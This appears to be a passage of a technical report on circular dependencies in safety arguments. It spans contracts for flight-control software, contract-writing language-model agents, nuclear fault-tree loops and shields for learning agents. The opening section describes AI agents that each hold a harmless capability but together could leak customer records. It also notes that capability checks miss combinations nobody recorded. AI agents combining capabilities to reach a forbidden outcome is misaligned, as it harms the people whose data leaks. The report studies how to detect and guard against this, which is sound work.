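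Components that are harmless separately can also cause harm in combination. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) studies AI agents that pool their capabilities. Some capabilities require several others at once. In Spera's example of a travel-booking system, finding the best price requires a user profile, a flight search and a hotel search. An ordinary arrow links one node to one other, so Spera uses "hyperedges", which can lead from a set of nodes to a new one and take effect only when the whole set is present.

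The central example has three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, and one hyperedge, from *u*₁ and *u*₂ together to *f*. For instance, *u*₁ could be reading a company's customer records, *u*₂ sending messages outside the company, and *f* leaking the records, which is forbidden. The closure of a set contains everything that its members can eventually produce:

| Starting capabilities | Closure | Contains *f*? |
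|---|---|---|
| *u*₁ | *u*₁ | No |
| *u*₂ | *u*₂ | No |
| *u*₁ and *u*₂ | *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f* | Yes |

An agent with only *u*₁ and an agent with only *u*₂ can leak the records together, but neither can do so alone. There is no cycle, since *f* depends on *u*₁ and *u*₂, which don't depend on anything. If every capability needed only one other, then anything the two agents could reach together, one of them could reach alone.

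If a safety case inferred "the system cannot leak the records" from the two agents' separate certificates, that step would be invalid even though the graph was acyclic. Contracts with explicit assumptions would expose the error. To guarantee that the first agent cannot cause a leak, its contract would have to include the assumption that nobody else supplies *u*₂, and nobody could discharge that assumption in the assembled system.

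Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The paper's contribution is applying the mathematics to AI agents, and a provisional patent covers the methods. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 task records from two public collections of tool-use tasks contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This shows that such dependencies are common, but not how often they lead to harm.

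Software can check a particular team of agents in time proportional to the size of the hypergraph. It pools the agents' capabilities and computes the closure by the same procedure used to find the least solution. Spera also proposes listing all the minimal unsafe sets in advance, meaning unsafe sets that become safe if any one member is removed, so that software can compare each new team with the list.

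The closure algorithm can quickly decide whether a given set belongs on this list by running once on the whole set and once more with each member left out. The paper states that this problem is coNP-complete, which would make a fast method very unlikely, but this appears to be a mistake. The main obstacle is the length of the list. If *f* requires 20 things and there are two ways to obtain each, there are more than a million minimal unsafe sets.

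Both methods can use only the hyperedges that someone has recorded. If nobody has noticed that access to the records and the ability to send messages together make a leak possible, the closure of *u*₁ and *u*₂ will not contain *f*, and the software will classify the pair as safe.

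## How verification tools handle mutually dependent contracts

An argument with a cycle in its dependency graph may or may not be sound, and engineers who do the induction by hand can easily make mistakes. Some tools therefore build a sound circular rule into their checks, so engineers only have to write the contracts. Others also write the contracts or search for them.

### AGREE and the order of components

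AGREE, the Assume Guarantee Reasoning Environment, checks contracts on models of aircraft and other embedded systems. The aerospace company Rockwell Collins developed it with the University of Minnesota. Backes (2016), in *AGREE tool demonstration*, counted 16 publications about its uses. Engineers describe the system's architecture in AADL, a standard modelling language, and attach a contract to each component. All the components run on the same clock, so a run is a sequence of steps. At each step, a component must keep its guarantees if its assumptions have been true at every step up to and including that one.

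AGREE has to prove that every component's assumptions hold in the assembled system, and that the components' guarantees then imply the system's guarantee. Circular reasoning can enter in the first of these tasks. Backes, Cofer and colleagues (2015), in *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System*, begin with a formula that turns out to be unsound. In slightly simplified notation, AGREE would have to prove the following for every component c:

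```
      H(assume(S))
  and Z(H(guar(w)))  for every component w
  and H(guar(v))     for every component v other than c
  implies  assume(c)
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | The whole system |
| c, v, w | Components of S |
| assume(c), guar(c) | All the assumptions of c, or all its guarantees, joined by "and" |
| H(x) | x has been true at every step so far, including the present one |
| Z(x) | x was true at the previous step; at the first step, Z(x) counts as true |

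The first line lets the proof use the system's assumptions about its surroundings. The second adds every component's guarantees at earlier steps, including c's own. The third adds the other components' guarantees at the present step, which makes the formula unsound.

Backes and colleagues show why with two components, w and v, that each take the other's output as input. Each assumes that its input is positive and guarantees that its output is positive. The assumption of w is therefore the guarantee of v, which the third line supplies, so the formula is true for w, and for v by the same reasoning. But if each component copies its input to its output within the same step, both meet their contracts and both outputs could still be −1 forever, because nothing in the system determines their value.

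AGREE avoids the problem by putting the components in a fixed order and changing the third line:

```
  and H(guar(v))     for every component v that comes before c
```

The proof can still use every component's guarantees from earlier steps, but from the current step it can use only the guarantees of components earlier in the order. The proof for whichever of w and v comes first therefore has no guarantees to use at the first step, and the check fails.

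A delay in v would make the pair sound. Suppose v outputs 1 at the first step and afterwards outputs its input from one step earlier. It then needs to assume only that its earlier inputs were positive. If v comes first in the order, this assumption follows from w's guarantees at earlier steps, and w's assumption follows from v's guarantee at the current step. The corrected formula is sound by induction over steps and, within each step, over the order of components. *Compositional Verification of Architectural Models* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2012) describes AGREE's rules more fully.

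After proving all the assumptions, AGREE checks that H(assume(S)) and H(guar(c)) for every component c together imply guar(S). (The paper prints the overall goal as H(assume(S)) implies assume(S), which is always true, but its text makes clear that the conclusion should be guar(S).)

The order ranks whole components, so AGREE can raise the same false alarms as a component-level check for cycles. If the warehouse robot's detector and controller share a computer and each relies on the other at the current step, AGREE rejects the argument whichever is ranked first, even when their claims do not form a cycle. The engineers could avoid this by modelling the detector as two components. A poorly chosen order can also make AGREE reject a sound argument, but it cannot make AGREE accept an unsound one.

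### A flight-control system with four computers

Backes and colleagues tried AGREE on a flight-control system that NASA designed for a simulated transport aircraft. Four computers check each other, and each sends its own signal to the actuators that move the aircraft's control surfaces. The redundant actuators push on the same surface in parallel, so the average of the four signals matters more than any one of them.

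A computer whose signal has failed sends zero, and each of the *k* working computers multiplies its signal by 4/*k* to compensate. When two have failed, the average is (2*x* + 2*y* + 0 + 0)/4, which equals the average of the two remaining signals, *x* and *y*. Each computer therefore relies on correct information about the other three. If one wrongly registered the other three as failed, it would multiply its signal by 4 while the others left theirs unchanged, and the average could reach 1.75 times the intended maximum.

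The original requirements asked for a certain quality of handling after one or two failures, measured on the Cooper-Harper scale. Pilots' ratings on this scale are subjective, so the researchers substituted two precise conditions that they considered necessary for good handling. The average signal to each actuator must stay within fixed bounds however many units fail, and the number of valid signals must never rise. (The paper's English version of the second condition has the number of failed units falling, which is the opposite of its formula.)

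The contracts covered five kinds of component:

| Component | Task | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control system | Contains the four computers | 2 |
| Flight control computer | Contains the three parts below | 9 |
| Output selection | Sets the signal to each actuator | 9 |
| Input selection | Chooses one value from several sensors | 11 |
| Control laws | Calculates the commands | 1 |

On a laptop, AGREE took 7 seconds to prove the whole system's contract from the four computers' contracts. It took 115 seconds to prove one computer's contract from the contracts of its three parts, and this proof covered all four computers because their contracts were identical.

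Backes and colleagues found one of the errors they describe just by writing a requirement as a formula. The input selection component was supposed to average all four sensor values if their range was less than a set tolerance, and the middle two if it was greater. The requirement did not cover a range exactly equal to the tolerance, so in that case the component could have chosen any value. The researchers think they would otherwise have found this gap later, when proving the control laws' assumptions about their inputs.

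A proof attempt revealed another error. The aircraft takes some measurements with two sensors and also gets a roughly equivalent value from a unit that combines satellite and inertial navigation. The requirement was to use the navigation unit's value whenever the two sensors disagreed. AGREE produced a counterexample in which only the second sensor agreed with the navigation unit, and the design averaged those two values. NASA's experts decided that the design was right and the requirement was wrong.

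A separate check, called realizability analysis, tests whether any component could meet a given contract for every allowed input. It found a conflict in the output selection. One requirement set the multiplier to 0 if the actuator's signal had failed, and another set it to 1 if the computer's data link had failed. If both failed, the multiplier had to be 0 and 1 at once. Neither the engineers who wrote the requirements nor those who turned them into formulas had noticed the conflict. They resolved it by giving priority to the requirement for a failed actuator signal.

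Contradictory guarantees are dangerous in a compositional proof because the proof uses them as premises, and anything follows from a contradiction. AGREE could have "proved" that the average signal was within its bounds when both failures occur, whatever the computers did. Alur and Henzinger's rule that components must never block guards against the same danger.

None of the errors reported in the paper was a circular dependency. The study shows that contracts with an ordering rule are practical for a realistic design, but it does not show how often engineers write circular contracts that the rule has to reject. It also covers only part of the flight-control system and assumes that all the components share a clock, which the system's designers considered fair. In a system with several clocks, "the present step" would not mean the same thing for every component. The researchers were still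 adding support for such systems.

### Functions that call each other

Functions in a program also have contracts. A function's precondition is what must be true when another function calls it, and its postcondition is what it guarantees when it returns. A program verifier checks each function separately. Where one function calls another, the verifier checks that the called function's precondition holds and then assumes its postcondition.

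Mutually recursive functions call each other, so their contracts depend on each other. The following pair determines whether a whole number is even or odd:

```
even(n):  if n = 0, return true;   otherwise return odd(n − 1)
odd(n):   if n = 0, return false;  otherwise return even(n − 1)
```

Both preconditions require *n* to be at least 0. The postconditions require `even` to return true exactly when *n* is even, and `odd` to return true exactly when *n* is odd. The verifier checks each function by assuming the other's contract. It checks a function that calls itself in the same way, by assuming that function's own contract.

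This is sound for much the same reason as induction over time. Suppose some call returns a wrong answer, and consider the first call to do so. Every call it made had already returned a correct answer. The verifier has shown that the function returns a correct answer in that case, which is a contradiction. The same argument covers preconditions if we consider the first call that either breaks a precondition or returns a wrong answer.

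The argument applies only to calls that return. Consider another pair:

```
f(n):  return g(n)
g(n):  return f(n)
```

Both functions pass with the postcondition "the result is 7", since each returns whatever the other returns. They would also pass with "the result is 8", because no call ever returns a result that could contradict it. Logicians call this partial correctness, which means that if the program stops, its result is right. Total correctness also requires the program to stop. If the warehouse robot's software used such a pair to calculate a braking command, the command would never arrive, even though the functions had passed verification.

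Termination is a liveness property, so it needs a separate argument. The usual argument assigns each call a measure, typically a non-negative integer, and shows that every nested call has a smaller measure than the call that made it. Such a measure cannot decrease forever, so the calls cannot nest forever. Any loops in the functions must also end. For `even` and `odd`, the measure is *n*, which falls by 1 with each call, and the precondition keeps it from going below 0. No measure works for `f` and `g`, because it would have to fall from `f` to `g` and again from `g` back to `f`, even though *n* has not changed.

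Sometimes only one of the calls reduces *n*. Suppose `f(n)` calls `g(n)`, `g(n)` calls `f(n − 1)`, and both functions stop when *n* reaches 0. The measure can then be a pair of numbers, (*n*, 1) for `f(n)` and (*n*, 0) for `g(n)`, compared by the first number and then, if those are equal, by the second. The call from `f` to `g` reduces the second number, and the call from `g` to `f` reduces the first. AGREE's rule has the same structure, with the time step as the first number and the component's place in the order as the second. Each assumption relies either on an earlier step or on an earlier component at the same step.

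### AI agents that assume unpublished contracts

Writing contracts for a large program takes experts a long time. Recent tools use language models to write them, usually starting with functions that call no others and working upwards. In this order, a function's contract can't be written until those of the functions it calls are done, so mutually recursive functions have no starting point. *VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which every function has its own AI agent and all the agents can start at once.

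Each function has its own agent, and only that agent may change the function's contract. If the function calls others whose contracts are not yet available, the agent reads their code and works from a guess at their contracts. Frama-C/WP, a conventional verifier for C, checks the function's code against the contracts. The agent then publishes the function's contract.

Agents resolve conflicts by sending two kinds of message. When a function's contract changes, a "Supply" message notifies its callers' agents so that they can recheck their proofs. A "Demand" message requests a stronger postcondition or a weaker precondition from the agent of a called function. In one of the paper's examples, a function that reverses a list calls another that swaps the items at positions *i* and *j*. The swap function's agent has published a needless precondition that *i* must be at least *j*, which every call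 from the reversing function violates. The reversing function's agent demands its removal, and the swap function's agent removes it if it can still prove its function correct.

An agent has converged when it is idle, has proved all its obligations and has no messages waiting. By then it has checked its function against the contracts that the other agents published, so the guesses do not end up as evidence. Each agent has a limited number of working rounds, so the process always stops, but an agent that runs out of rounds has not converged.

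Lin and colleagues handle mutually recursive functions in the same way, by having the agents exchange messages until their contracts converge. The verifier also checks each function's code, because agreement between the agents would prove nothing by itself. Given these checks, the argument about the first wrong answer establishes partial correctness.

VERDICT's method does not establish total correctness. Lin and colleagues define a valid contract as one whose function always terminates with its postcondition true, but the paper mentions no decreasing measure for recursive calls. As described, the method would accept the non-terminating pair `f` and `g`. This matters less for VERDICT's main goal of ruling out runtime errors such as division by zero and invalid memory access, because these are safety violations. But endless recursion eventually uses up the program's memory, and none of the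 obligations the paper lists for the agents prevents that.

The paper's soundness claim also has a gap for recursive functions. The claim is that if all the agents in any part of a program have converged, that part's proof goals are valid as long as the preconditions of its entry functions are met. An entry function is one that no other function in that part calls. Suppose that `f(x)` divides 1 by *x* and then calls `g(x)`, that `g(x)` calls `f(x)`, and that both require *x* not to be 0. A part containing only these two functions has no entry function, so the claim implies that the division is safe for every *x*. But a call to `f(0)` from outside the pair would divide by zero. The claim could be repaired by counting every function that outside code may call as an entry function. The gap does not affect a complete program that starts from a main function that no other function calls.

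Lin and colleagues tested VERDICT on 15 C programs. The largest, with 210 functions and 20,423 lines of code, reads the X.509 certificates that identify websites and other parties online. With Claude Opus 4.5, VERDICT proved all its goals about runtime errors in an average of 339 minutes. Preguss, a tool that works upwards from the lowest functions, proved 58.3% of its own runtime-error goals for the program in 4,209 minutes with the same model. Experts had needed months to verify the program by hand.

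VERDICT proved only 90.6% of that program's other goals, which include postconditions and the preconditions of called functions. A proof about a runtime error is conditional if it relies on one of the unproved goals. The paper defines a goal as proved only when everything it depends on is proved too, but it counts runtime-error goals and the other goals separately in its results.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. On two programs with long chains of calls, VERDICT proved 99.7% of these other goals with the full system, but only 81% without Demand messages. Without guessed contracts, it still proved over 99%, but the agents sent 49 Demand messages instead of 28. Guessing therefore saves work but does not improve the final contracts. The paper reports no separate results for recursive functions. It notes that closely connected functions cause the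 most renegotiation, and suggests giving a whole strongly connected component to one agent, which could resolve the dependencies internally.

### Searching for assumptions that make a circular rule work

Engineers write the contracts for AGREE, and a language model writes them for VERDICT. *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Abd Elkader, Grumberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a method that finds the assumptions by systematic search. Abd Elkader's 2016 master's thesis, which has the same title, describes the method in detail.

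The method needs a model of each of two components, M₁ and M₂, as a set of states with actions that lead from one state to another. The components perform their shared actions together and their other actions separately. To prove that the system has a safety property P, the method looks for two assumptions, *g*₁ and *g*₂, that satisfy these premises:

1. In every sequence of actions by M₁, if all the actions before the last satisfy *g*₂, the whole sequence satisfies *g*₁.
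2. In every sequence of actions by M₂, if all the actions before the last satisfy *g*₁, the whole sequence satisfies *g*₂.
3. Any sequence that satisfies both *g*₁ and *g*₂ also satisfies P.

The rule can be proved sound by induction on the number of actions. Suitable assumptions exist whenever the system has property P, because complete descriptions of M₁ and M₂ always work. The aim of the search is to find much smaller ones.

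The thesis gives the example of a component that sends items to a second component, which acknowledges them. P is the property that sends and acknowledgements alternate, starting with a send. Neither component ensures this alone. The first can accept two acknowledgements in a row, and the second can accept two sends in a row. The search found assumptions that amount to the following, counting only sends and acknowledgements:

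- *g*₁: there are never two sends in a row.
- *g*₂: the first action, the third, the fifth and so on are all sends.

Together these imply P. The first action must be a send, the second cannot be another send, the third must be a send, and so on. The sender satisfies *g*₁ as long as the acknowledgements have arrived in turn, and the receiver satisfies *g*₂ as long as the sends have arrived in turn.

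The search proceeds in rounds:

1. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, proposes a pair of assumptions with as few states as possible.
2. The method checks the three premises. If they all hold, it has proved P.
3. If a premise fails, the method obtains a sequence of actions that shows why. It then checks whether the two components could really perform this sequence together and break P. If they could, it reports the sequence as a fault in the system.
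4. Otherwise, it adds a constraint that rules out the same failure and returns to the first stage.

The constraints have to connect the two assumptions. Suppose the first premise fails because M₁ can perform a sequence σ followed by an action *a*, where σ satisfies *g*₂ but σ followed by *a* does not satisfy *g*₁. Either *g*₂ must become stricter and exclude σ, or *g*₁ must become looser and allow σ followed by *a*. The method records these options as an "or" constraint, and the solver chooses between them based on all the other constraints. If no pair of assumptions of a given size satisfies the constraints, the solver tries a larger size. Abd Elkader proves that the search always ends with either a real fault or the smallest possible pair of assumptions, measured by total number of states.

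The thesis compares this method with an established one that uses the acyclic rule. The older method builds a single assumption with L*, an algorithm that learns a state model by asking questions about which sequences it should allow. The comparison covers 14 versions of four systems, with a limit of 1,800 seconds for each. These are the results for the largest version of each system:

| System | Circular: time | Circular: states in both assumptions | Acyclic: time | Acyclic: states in the assumption |
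|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol station, 5 customers | 309 s | 6 | over 1,800 s | over 207 |
| Chiron (user interface), 5 event handlers | 34 s | 4 | 33 s | 122 |
| Client and server, 9 clients | 250 s | 12 | 725 s | 2,816 |
| NASA rover, 4 users | 1,221 s | 11 | over 1,800 s | over 1,210 |

The circular method produced smaller assumptions than the acyclic method in all 14 cases. It was faster in ten, slower in three and equally fast in one. Its assumptions can be smaller because they only have to describe how each component behaves when combined with the other. The acyclic assumption has to cover everything one component could do in any environment, including behaviour that the other component never triggers.

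Namjoshi and Trefler's translation between circular and acyclic proofs implies that the circular rule cannot prove anything the acyclic rule cannot. Its benefit is a smaller search, but small assumptions do not always make the remaining checks easier. For the largest version of Chiron, checking one premise of the circular rule involved 258,456 states, compared with at most 138,537 for the acyclic rule. The method also needs complete models of both components, which suppliers may be unwilling to share and which nobody has for a large neural network.

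Some recent tools still use only acyclic rules. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) chains contracts so that the guarantee of one component is the assumption of the next, and leaves circular rules to future work. One of its examples is a simplified protocol for making several databases all commit a transaction or all abort it. The databases report to a coordinator when they are ready, and the coordinator orders them to commit or abort. Messages pass in both directions, but the coordinator's contract makes no assumption about the databases. It guarantees that the coordinator orders a commit only after all the databases have reported that they are ready, and that it never orders both a commit and an abort. Given that guarantee, the databases never disagree about the outcome.

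## Circular logic in the fault trees of nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have dealt with circular dependencies since at least the early 1980s. A power plant's support systems depend on each other, because generators need cooling and cooling pumps need electricity. As with the warehouse robot's certificates, a loop means that more than one answer satisfies the equations, although the engineers are analyzing how systems fail rather than whether claims about them are true.

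### How joining fault trees creates loops

A fault tree is a diagram showing which combinations of faults can cause a particular failure. Engineers have used fault trees since the early 1960s, according to *BFL* (2022), which presents a formal language for asking questions about them. The failure at the top of the tree, such as damage to the reactor core, is the top event. The faults at the bottom, such as a broken pump motor, are basic events. Gates connect the basic events to the top event. An OR gate fails if at least one of its inputs fails, and an AND gate fails only if all of them do.

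Analysts use the tree to find minimal cut sets. A cut set is a group of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. For example, if either of two pumps can cool a reactor, the failure of both pumps is a minimal cut set. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) points out that standard trees contain no negation, so adding faults to a cut set can never make the system work again. A probabilistic risk assessment combines the cut sets with the probabilities of the basic events to estimate how often an accident would happen.

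*BFL* defines a fault tree as a graph without cycles, and a tree for a single system usually fits this definition. Joining the trees of several systems can create a cycle. For example, the diesel generator's tree might include the event "room cooling fails" and refer to the room cooling tree for its causes. That tree might refer to the electricity supply, which depends on the diesel generator. Once analysts replace each reference with the tree it names, the generator appears beneath itself, and a program that follows the branches downwards never finishes.

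*Identifying and resolving circular logic in fault trees* (2013), a study of the AP1000 reactor, describes a common pattern in which one system needs a second in order to start, and the second later needs the first in order to keep running. In *Logical Loop Breaking Method in Fault Tree Analysis* (2005), Jung, Yang and Ha counted 2,650 logical loops in the core damage fault tree for units 3 and 4 of the Ulchin plant in South Korea.

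### Two systems with two solutions

Suppose system A fails if fault *a* occurs or system B fails, and system B fails if fault *b* occurs or system A fails:

```
A = a or B
B = b or A
```

Substituting the second equation into the first gives A = *a* or *b* or A. If either fault occurs, A must fail. If neither occurs, the equation reduces to A = A, which is true whether A works or not.

The least solution contains only the failures that the faults force, so each system fails exactly when *a* or *b* occurs. If the faults are independent and have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, each system fails with probability

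1 − (0.99 × 0.98) = 0.0298

In the other solution, systems A and B have both failed although nothing is broken. Each is down because the other is down. This solution gives a failure probability of 1.

Many loops reduce to the form X = *p* or (*q* and X), where *p* and *q* depend only on basic events. Jung and colleagues argue that the correct answer is normally X = *p*, because a cut set has to make the failure certain. If *p* occurs, X fails. If only *q* occurs, the equation becomes X = X, which holds whether or not X fails. This argument shows that *q* alone does not force X to fail, but it does not show that X would work.

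*Analytic Methods to Calculate Fault Trees with Loops* (Porotsky, 2016) fills this gap by following the plant through time. Suppose every system works at first, faults occur one after another, and nobody repairs them. Until *p* occurs, X is still working, so the "*q* and X" part of the equation cannot make X fail. The first failure has to come from outside the loop. The paper extends this argument to trees with any number of interlocking loops, provided that all their gates can be built from AND and OR. This is the same reasoning used to find the first broken guarantee in a circular assume-guarantee proof.

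Under such conditions, analysts can often leave time out of the calculation. *Efficient Analysis of Cyclic Redundancy Architectures via Boolean Fault Propagation* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2022) does this for systems with several copies of each component and cyclic dependencies between them. Analyzing such systems had previously required slow reasoning about sequences of events.

### When the other solution is the real one

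If A and B are both off and each needs the other to start, both will stay off even though nothing is broken, as in the second solution. The same equations describe a running plant, so the analyst has to supply the initial condition.

Lim, Han and Yang (2011), in *How to Avoid the Generation of Circular Logic in a FTA*, turn this into a rule. The analyst expands the equations until the system's own failure reappears on the right-hand side. If the system was on standby, the analyst replaces that repeated failure with "true", because a generator that has not started cannot supply anything. If the system was running, the replacement is "false". Using "true" gives the greatest solution of the equation, and using "false" gives the least.

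They illustrate the rule with an electric generator in two situations:

| | Generator on standby | Generator already running |
|---|---|---|
| What the generator needs | A start signal, or staff who start it by hand | An external cooler, or its internal cooling device |
| What the signal generator or cooler needs | Electricity from its internal source or from the generator | Electricity from its internal source or from the generator |
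| Minimal cut sets | 1. Mechanical fault in the generator<br>2. No manual start, and a mechanical fault in the signal generator<br>3. No manual start, and no internal source | 1. Mechanical fault in the generator<br>2. Fault in the internal cooling device, and a mechanical fault in the external cooler |

The standby case has an extra cut set. If nobody can start the generator by hand and the signal generator has lost its internal source, no start signal arrives, so the generator cannot supply the missing electricity. The corresponding pair of faults does no harm to a running generator, because the generator keeps the external cooler running.

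*Characteristics of a Circular Logic and Its Treatment* (Lim, Han and Yang, 2007) describes two loops through the same backup diesel generator in a model of Ulchin 3 and 4. In the first, the plant control system sends the diesel's start signal and draws its electricity from either a battery or a distribution board that the diesel feeds. If the battery is dead, the diesel cannot start, so the repeated diesel failure has to count as true. In the second, the diesel depends on room cooling that runs on the diesel's own electricity. The diesel can start without cooling and then power it, so the repeated failure counts as false. Because the two loops need opposite settings, a single setting for the whole fault tree would get one of them wrong.

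Repairs can have the same effect as a cold start. In an example from Porotsky, A can develop a repairable fault, and each system has a backup that protects it when the other system fails. Suppose A's own fault occurs first and both backups then fail. A is down, so B goes down too. After staff repair A's fault, neither system can restart because each needs the other to be running. If A's own fault had never occurred, the same two backup failures would have left both systems running. The same parts are broken at the end of both histories, so no method that uses only the final list of broken parts can give the right answer for both.

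Applying the rule about initial conditions therefore requires information that the tree does not contain. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the initial state can be hard to determine in a complicated accident sequence.

### Breaking loops by hand

The traditional remedy is to redraw the trees without some of the links. Jung and colleagues trace guidance on doing this by hand to a 1983 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst looks for a weak dependency in a system's tree and makes a second version of the tree without it.

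Deleting a link can hide a failure combination. Suppose the plant suffers damage only if A and B both fail. An analyst who deletes B's dependence on A is left with two equations:

```
A = a or B
B = b
```

A's failure probability is still correct, because either *a* or *b* brings A down. But the joined tree no longer shows that *a* alone brings down both systems. It implies that both fail only when *b* occurs, with probability 0.02, when the true figure is 0.0298. Yang, Han and Jin warn in *Treatment of Logical Loops in PSA for Risk Based Decision Making* that after such an omission, staff might take one system out of service for maintenance, believing that the other doesn't depend on it.

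A badly chosen break can also invent a combination. Yang and colleagues tested a simplified model of a CANDU plant, a Canadian type of reactor, with five loops among its support systems. Normal electric power needs service water or a backup for it, and service water needs both normal power and compressed air. One correct cut set for core damage begins with a disturbance that shuts the reactor down and adds three faults:

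- The backup for service water fails.
- The compressed-air equipment fails.
- Emergency power fails.

The compressed-air fault stops the service water. Without the backup, normal power then fails too, and emergency power is unavailable to replace it. The tree whose circular logic was broken manually omits the compressed-air fault from this cut set. Nothing in the shorter cut set stops the service water, so normal power should still be available. The tree treats the service water and normal power as having caused each other to fail, with no initial fault.

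This error also changed the ranking of equipment by importance. The manual method overstated the importance of the service water backup and understated the importance of faults in the normal power equipment. A plant that used this ranking to plan its tests would put too much effort into the backup and too little into the power equipment. The failure rates in the example were assumed, so the sizes of these errors are weak evidence about real plants. Yang and colleagues also accept that breaking the loops manually does not always cause errors.

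Different analysts can also break the same loop in different places. *Development of an analytical method to break logical loops* (Jung and Han, 2005) suggests that this inconsistency could be a major source of uncertainty in fault tree results.

### Analytical methods

Yang and colleagues' method expands the tree from the top and records the systems it has passed through. When a branch returns to one of them, the method deletes the combination containing the repeated system. For A, it expands B into "*b* or A", deletes the returning A, and obtains "*a* or *b*". It then expands B from the beginning and again obtains "*a* or *b*". The manual break failed because it used one shortened version of B everywhere, whereas Yang's method shortens B only inside the tree for A.

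Jung and Han first use algebra to find loop-free equations for whole systems. They then alter the detailed fault trees to match these equations and pass the result to an ordinary fault tree program.

Analysts can also solve the equations by iteration. They first assume that the systems don't depend on each other, which gives A = *a* and B = *b*, and then repeatedly substitute the latest answers into the original equations. After one round both answers are "*a* or *b*", and a further round changes nothing. This is the procedure for finding a least solution, with failures in place of accepted claims. *A recursive method for breaking complex logic loops in Boolean system models* (Vaurio, 2007) presents an iterative method that finishes after finitely many rounds and gives correct expressions for the intermediate gates as well as the top events.

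Yang and colleagues found that iteration and their own method gave identical results for the CANDU model. They preferred their method because it needed only one pass, whereas iteration required an analyst to review the cut sets after every round. Iteration can be faster when a computer does the reviewing. In *A top-down iteration algorithm for Monte Carlo method for probability estimation*, Han (2018) estimated the probability of top events by drawing random sets of faults and checking whether each set caused the failure. For a model of several reactors with 49,231 gates, iteration took 81 seconds for 100,000 samples. A version of Yang's method would have needed about 80,000 seconds, because a gate's state can depend on the path to it and the program must recalculate the state on each path.

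Han also tested a common shortcut, in which the program treats any gate it reaches a second time on a path as working and stores the results for use elsewhere in the tree. The shortcut gave wrong estimates for two of the eight models with loops, one 23% too low and the other about 130 times too high. In a tree of AND and OR gates, the shortcut can only miss failures, so the second error must have another cause, possibly gates that contain negation.

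These methods all give the least solution, which suits running systems, but they cannot identify which loops describe a start from standby. Jung and colleagues therefore ask analysts to find and correct these loops by hand before the software breaks the rest. In their example, a diesel generator has to start after the plant has lost all other power. It needs direct current from a battery or a battery charger, but the charger has no supply until the diesel runs. If the software deleted the loop, the fault tree would omit the case in which a dead battery prevents the start. The analyst has to record the charger as unavailable, so that the battery's failure alone prevents the diesel from starting.

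*A graphical method for breaking logical loops based on multi-tree structure* (Yang, Miao and Li, 2020) still describes logical loops as a longstanding challenge and offers a way to solve them with diagrams.

### The AP1000 study

Westinghouse designed the AP1000, a pressurised water reactor. The engineers who prepared its risk assessment wanted to remove the loops before they calculated any results, because loops discovered late delay the calculation. *Identifying and resolving circular logic in fault trees* describes how software found the loops and a specialist then mapped the dependencies and decided where to break them.

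The specialist could start before the other teams had finished modelling the support systems, and needed little help from them. The software checked that each proposed change removed the loops before the change went into the actual models. The engineers created or modified about seventy links from one system's tree to a support system. The loops were where experience suggested they would be, for example between component cooling water and compressed air, and between diesel generators and the ventilation that depends on them.

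The choice of break had to follow the risk assessment standard from the American engineering societies ASME and ANS. The standard requires analysts to resolve loops without unnecessary conservatism or non-conservatism, which would make the plant look more dangerous or safer, respectively, than it is. Both errors matter because plant staff use the results to compare pieces of equipment. As the CANDU example showed, exaggerating one risk can draw attention away from another.

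### From failures to claims

The way the AP1000 work was organised would suit a safety case well. As with the fault trees, loops between suppliers' arguments appear only when somebody combines the arguments. Software can find these loops, and an engineer can test a proposed repair on a copy of the combined graph. The rule for choosing a solution needs more care, because a fault tree lists failures while a safety case lists claims that things work.

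The least solution of a fault tree is optimistic because it includes as few failures as possible. In terms of success, A works if *a* has not occurred and B works. The least solution for failures is the greatest solution for claims that components work. An engineer who copied the usual nuclear practice of deleting the loop would therefore accept every claim in the loop that no outside fault had ruled out.

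In the warehouse robot example, the equations for A and B become two conditions. Suppose that the report is late if the detector has a fault or the robot is too fast, and that the robot is too fast if the controller has a fault or the report is late. If neither component has a fault, the least solution assigns zero probability to the collision with the parked trolley. Yet that collision occurred with both certificates correct, and the late report and the excessive speed each accounted for the other.

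Nuclear analysts can use the optimistic solution for running systems because instruments show that the systems are running. That observation does not depend on the loop, and it establishes the starting state, as the check at step 0 does in the induction over time. The robot's engineers need an equivalent check, along with certificates that hold from step to step. An initial condition cannot justify the brake test report and the maintenance log, which cite each other for the state of the brake pads. Neither document keeps the pads in good condition, so somebody has to inspect them.

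The standard's two-sided rule is also less suitable for a safety case, where wrongly rejecting a claim usually costs less than wrongly accepting one.

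## Contracts between learned controllers and between language-model agents

Power plant engineers know much less about how a learned controller or a large language model will choose its next action than about how the plant's pumps and generators work. Recent methods therefore attach contracts to the actions an agent may take rather than to its decision-making. Some of these methods allow circular dependencies between agents, while others exclude them or leave the question open.

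### Shields for agents that learn together

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. A shield is a separate program that blocks any action that could break a fixed safety rule, during training and afterwards. If several robots learn in the same warehouse, one central shield can allow every safe combination of actions, but the robots then depend on central control while they work. Giving each robot its own shield avoids this, but each shield then lacks information about what the other robots are about to do.

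*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows how a shield can keep a team from its highest reward, using two agents that each choose 0 or 1. We can picture them as robots at a crossing, where 0 means "wait" and 1 means "go". They collide only if both go, and the team's reward is highest if robot 1 goes while robot 2 waits. A shield that allows only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does must forbid both robots to go, so both wait forever. If robot 2 promises always to wait, robot 1's shield can allow robot 1 to go.

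Adalat and colleagues call a list of such promises, one for each agent, a contract. Each promise is a guarantee made on the assumption that all the other agents keep theirs. With two or more agents, these assumptions form a cycle. Every promise must be a safety property, and the promises together must imply the safety rule for the whole team.

### How the circular contract passes its check

The check covers the whole contract at once:

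1. For each promise, software builds a monitor that reads the run so far and enters a "bad" state once the agent has irreparably broken the promise.
2. It combines these monitors with a finite model of the environment. Each combined state records the positions of the robots and the state of every monitor.
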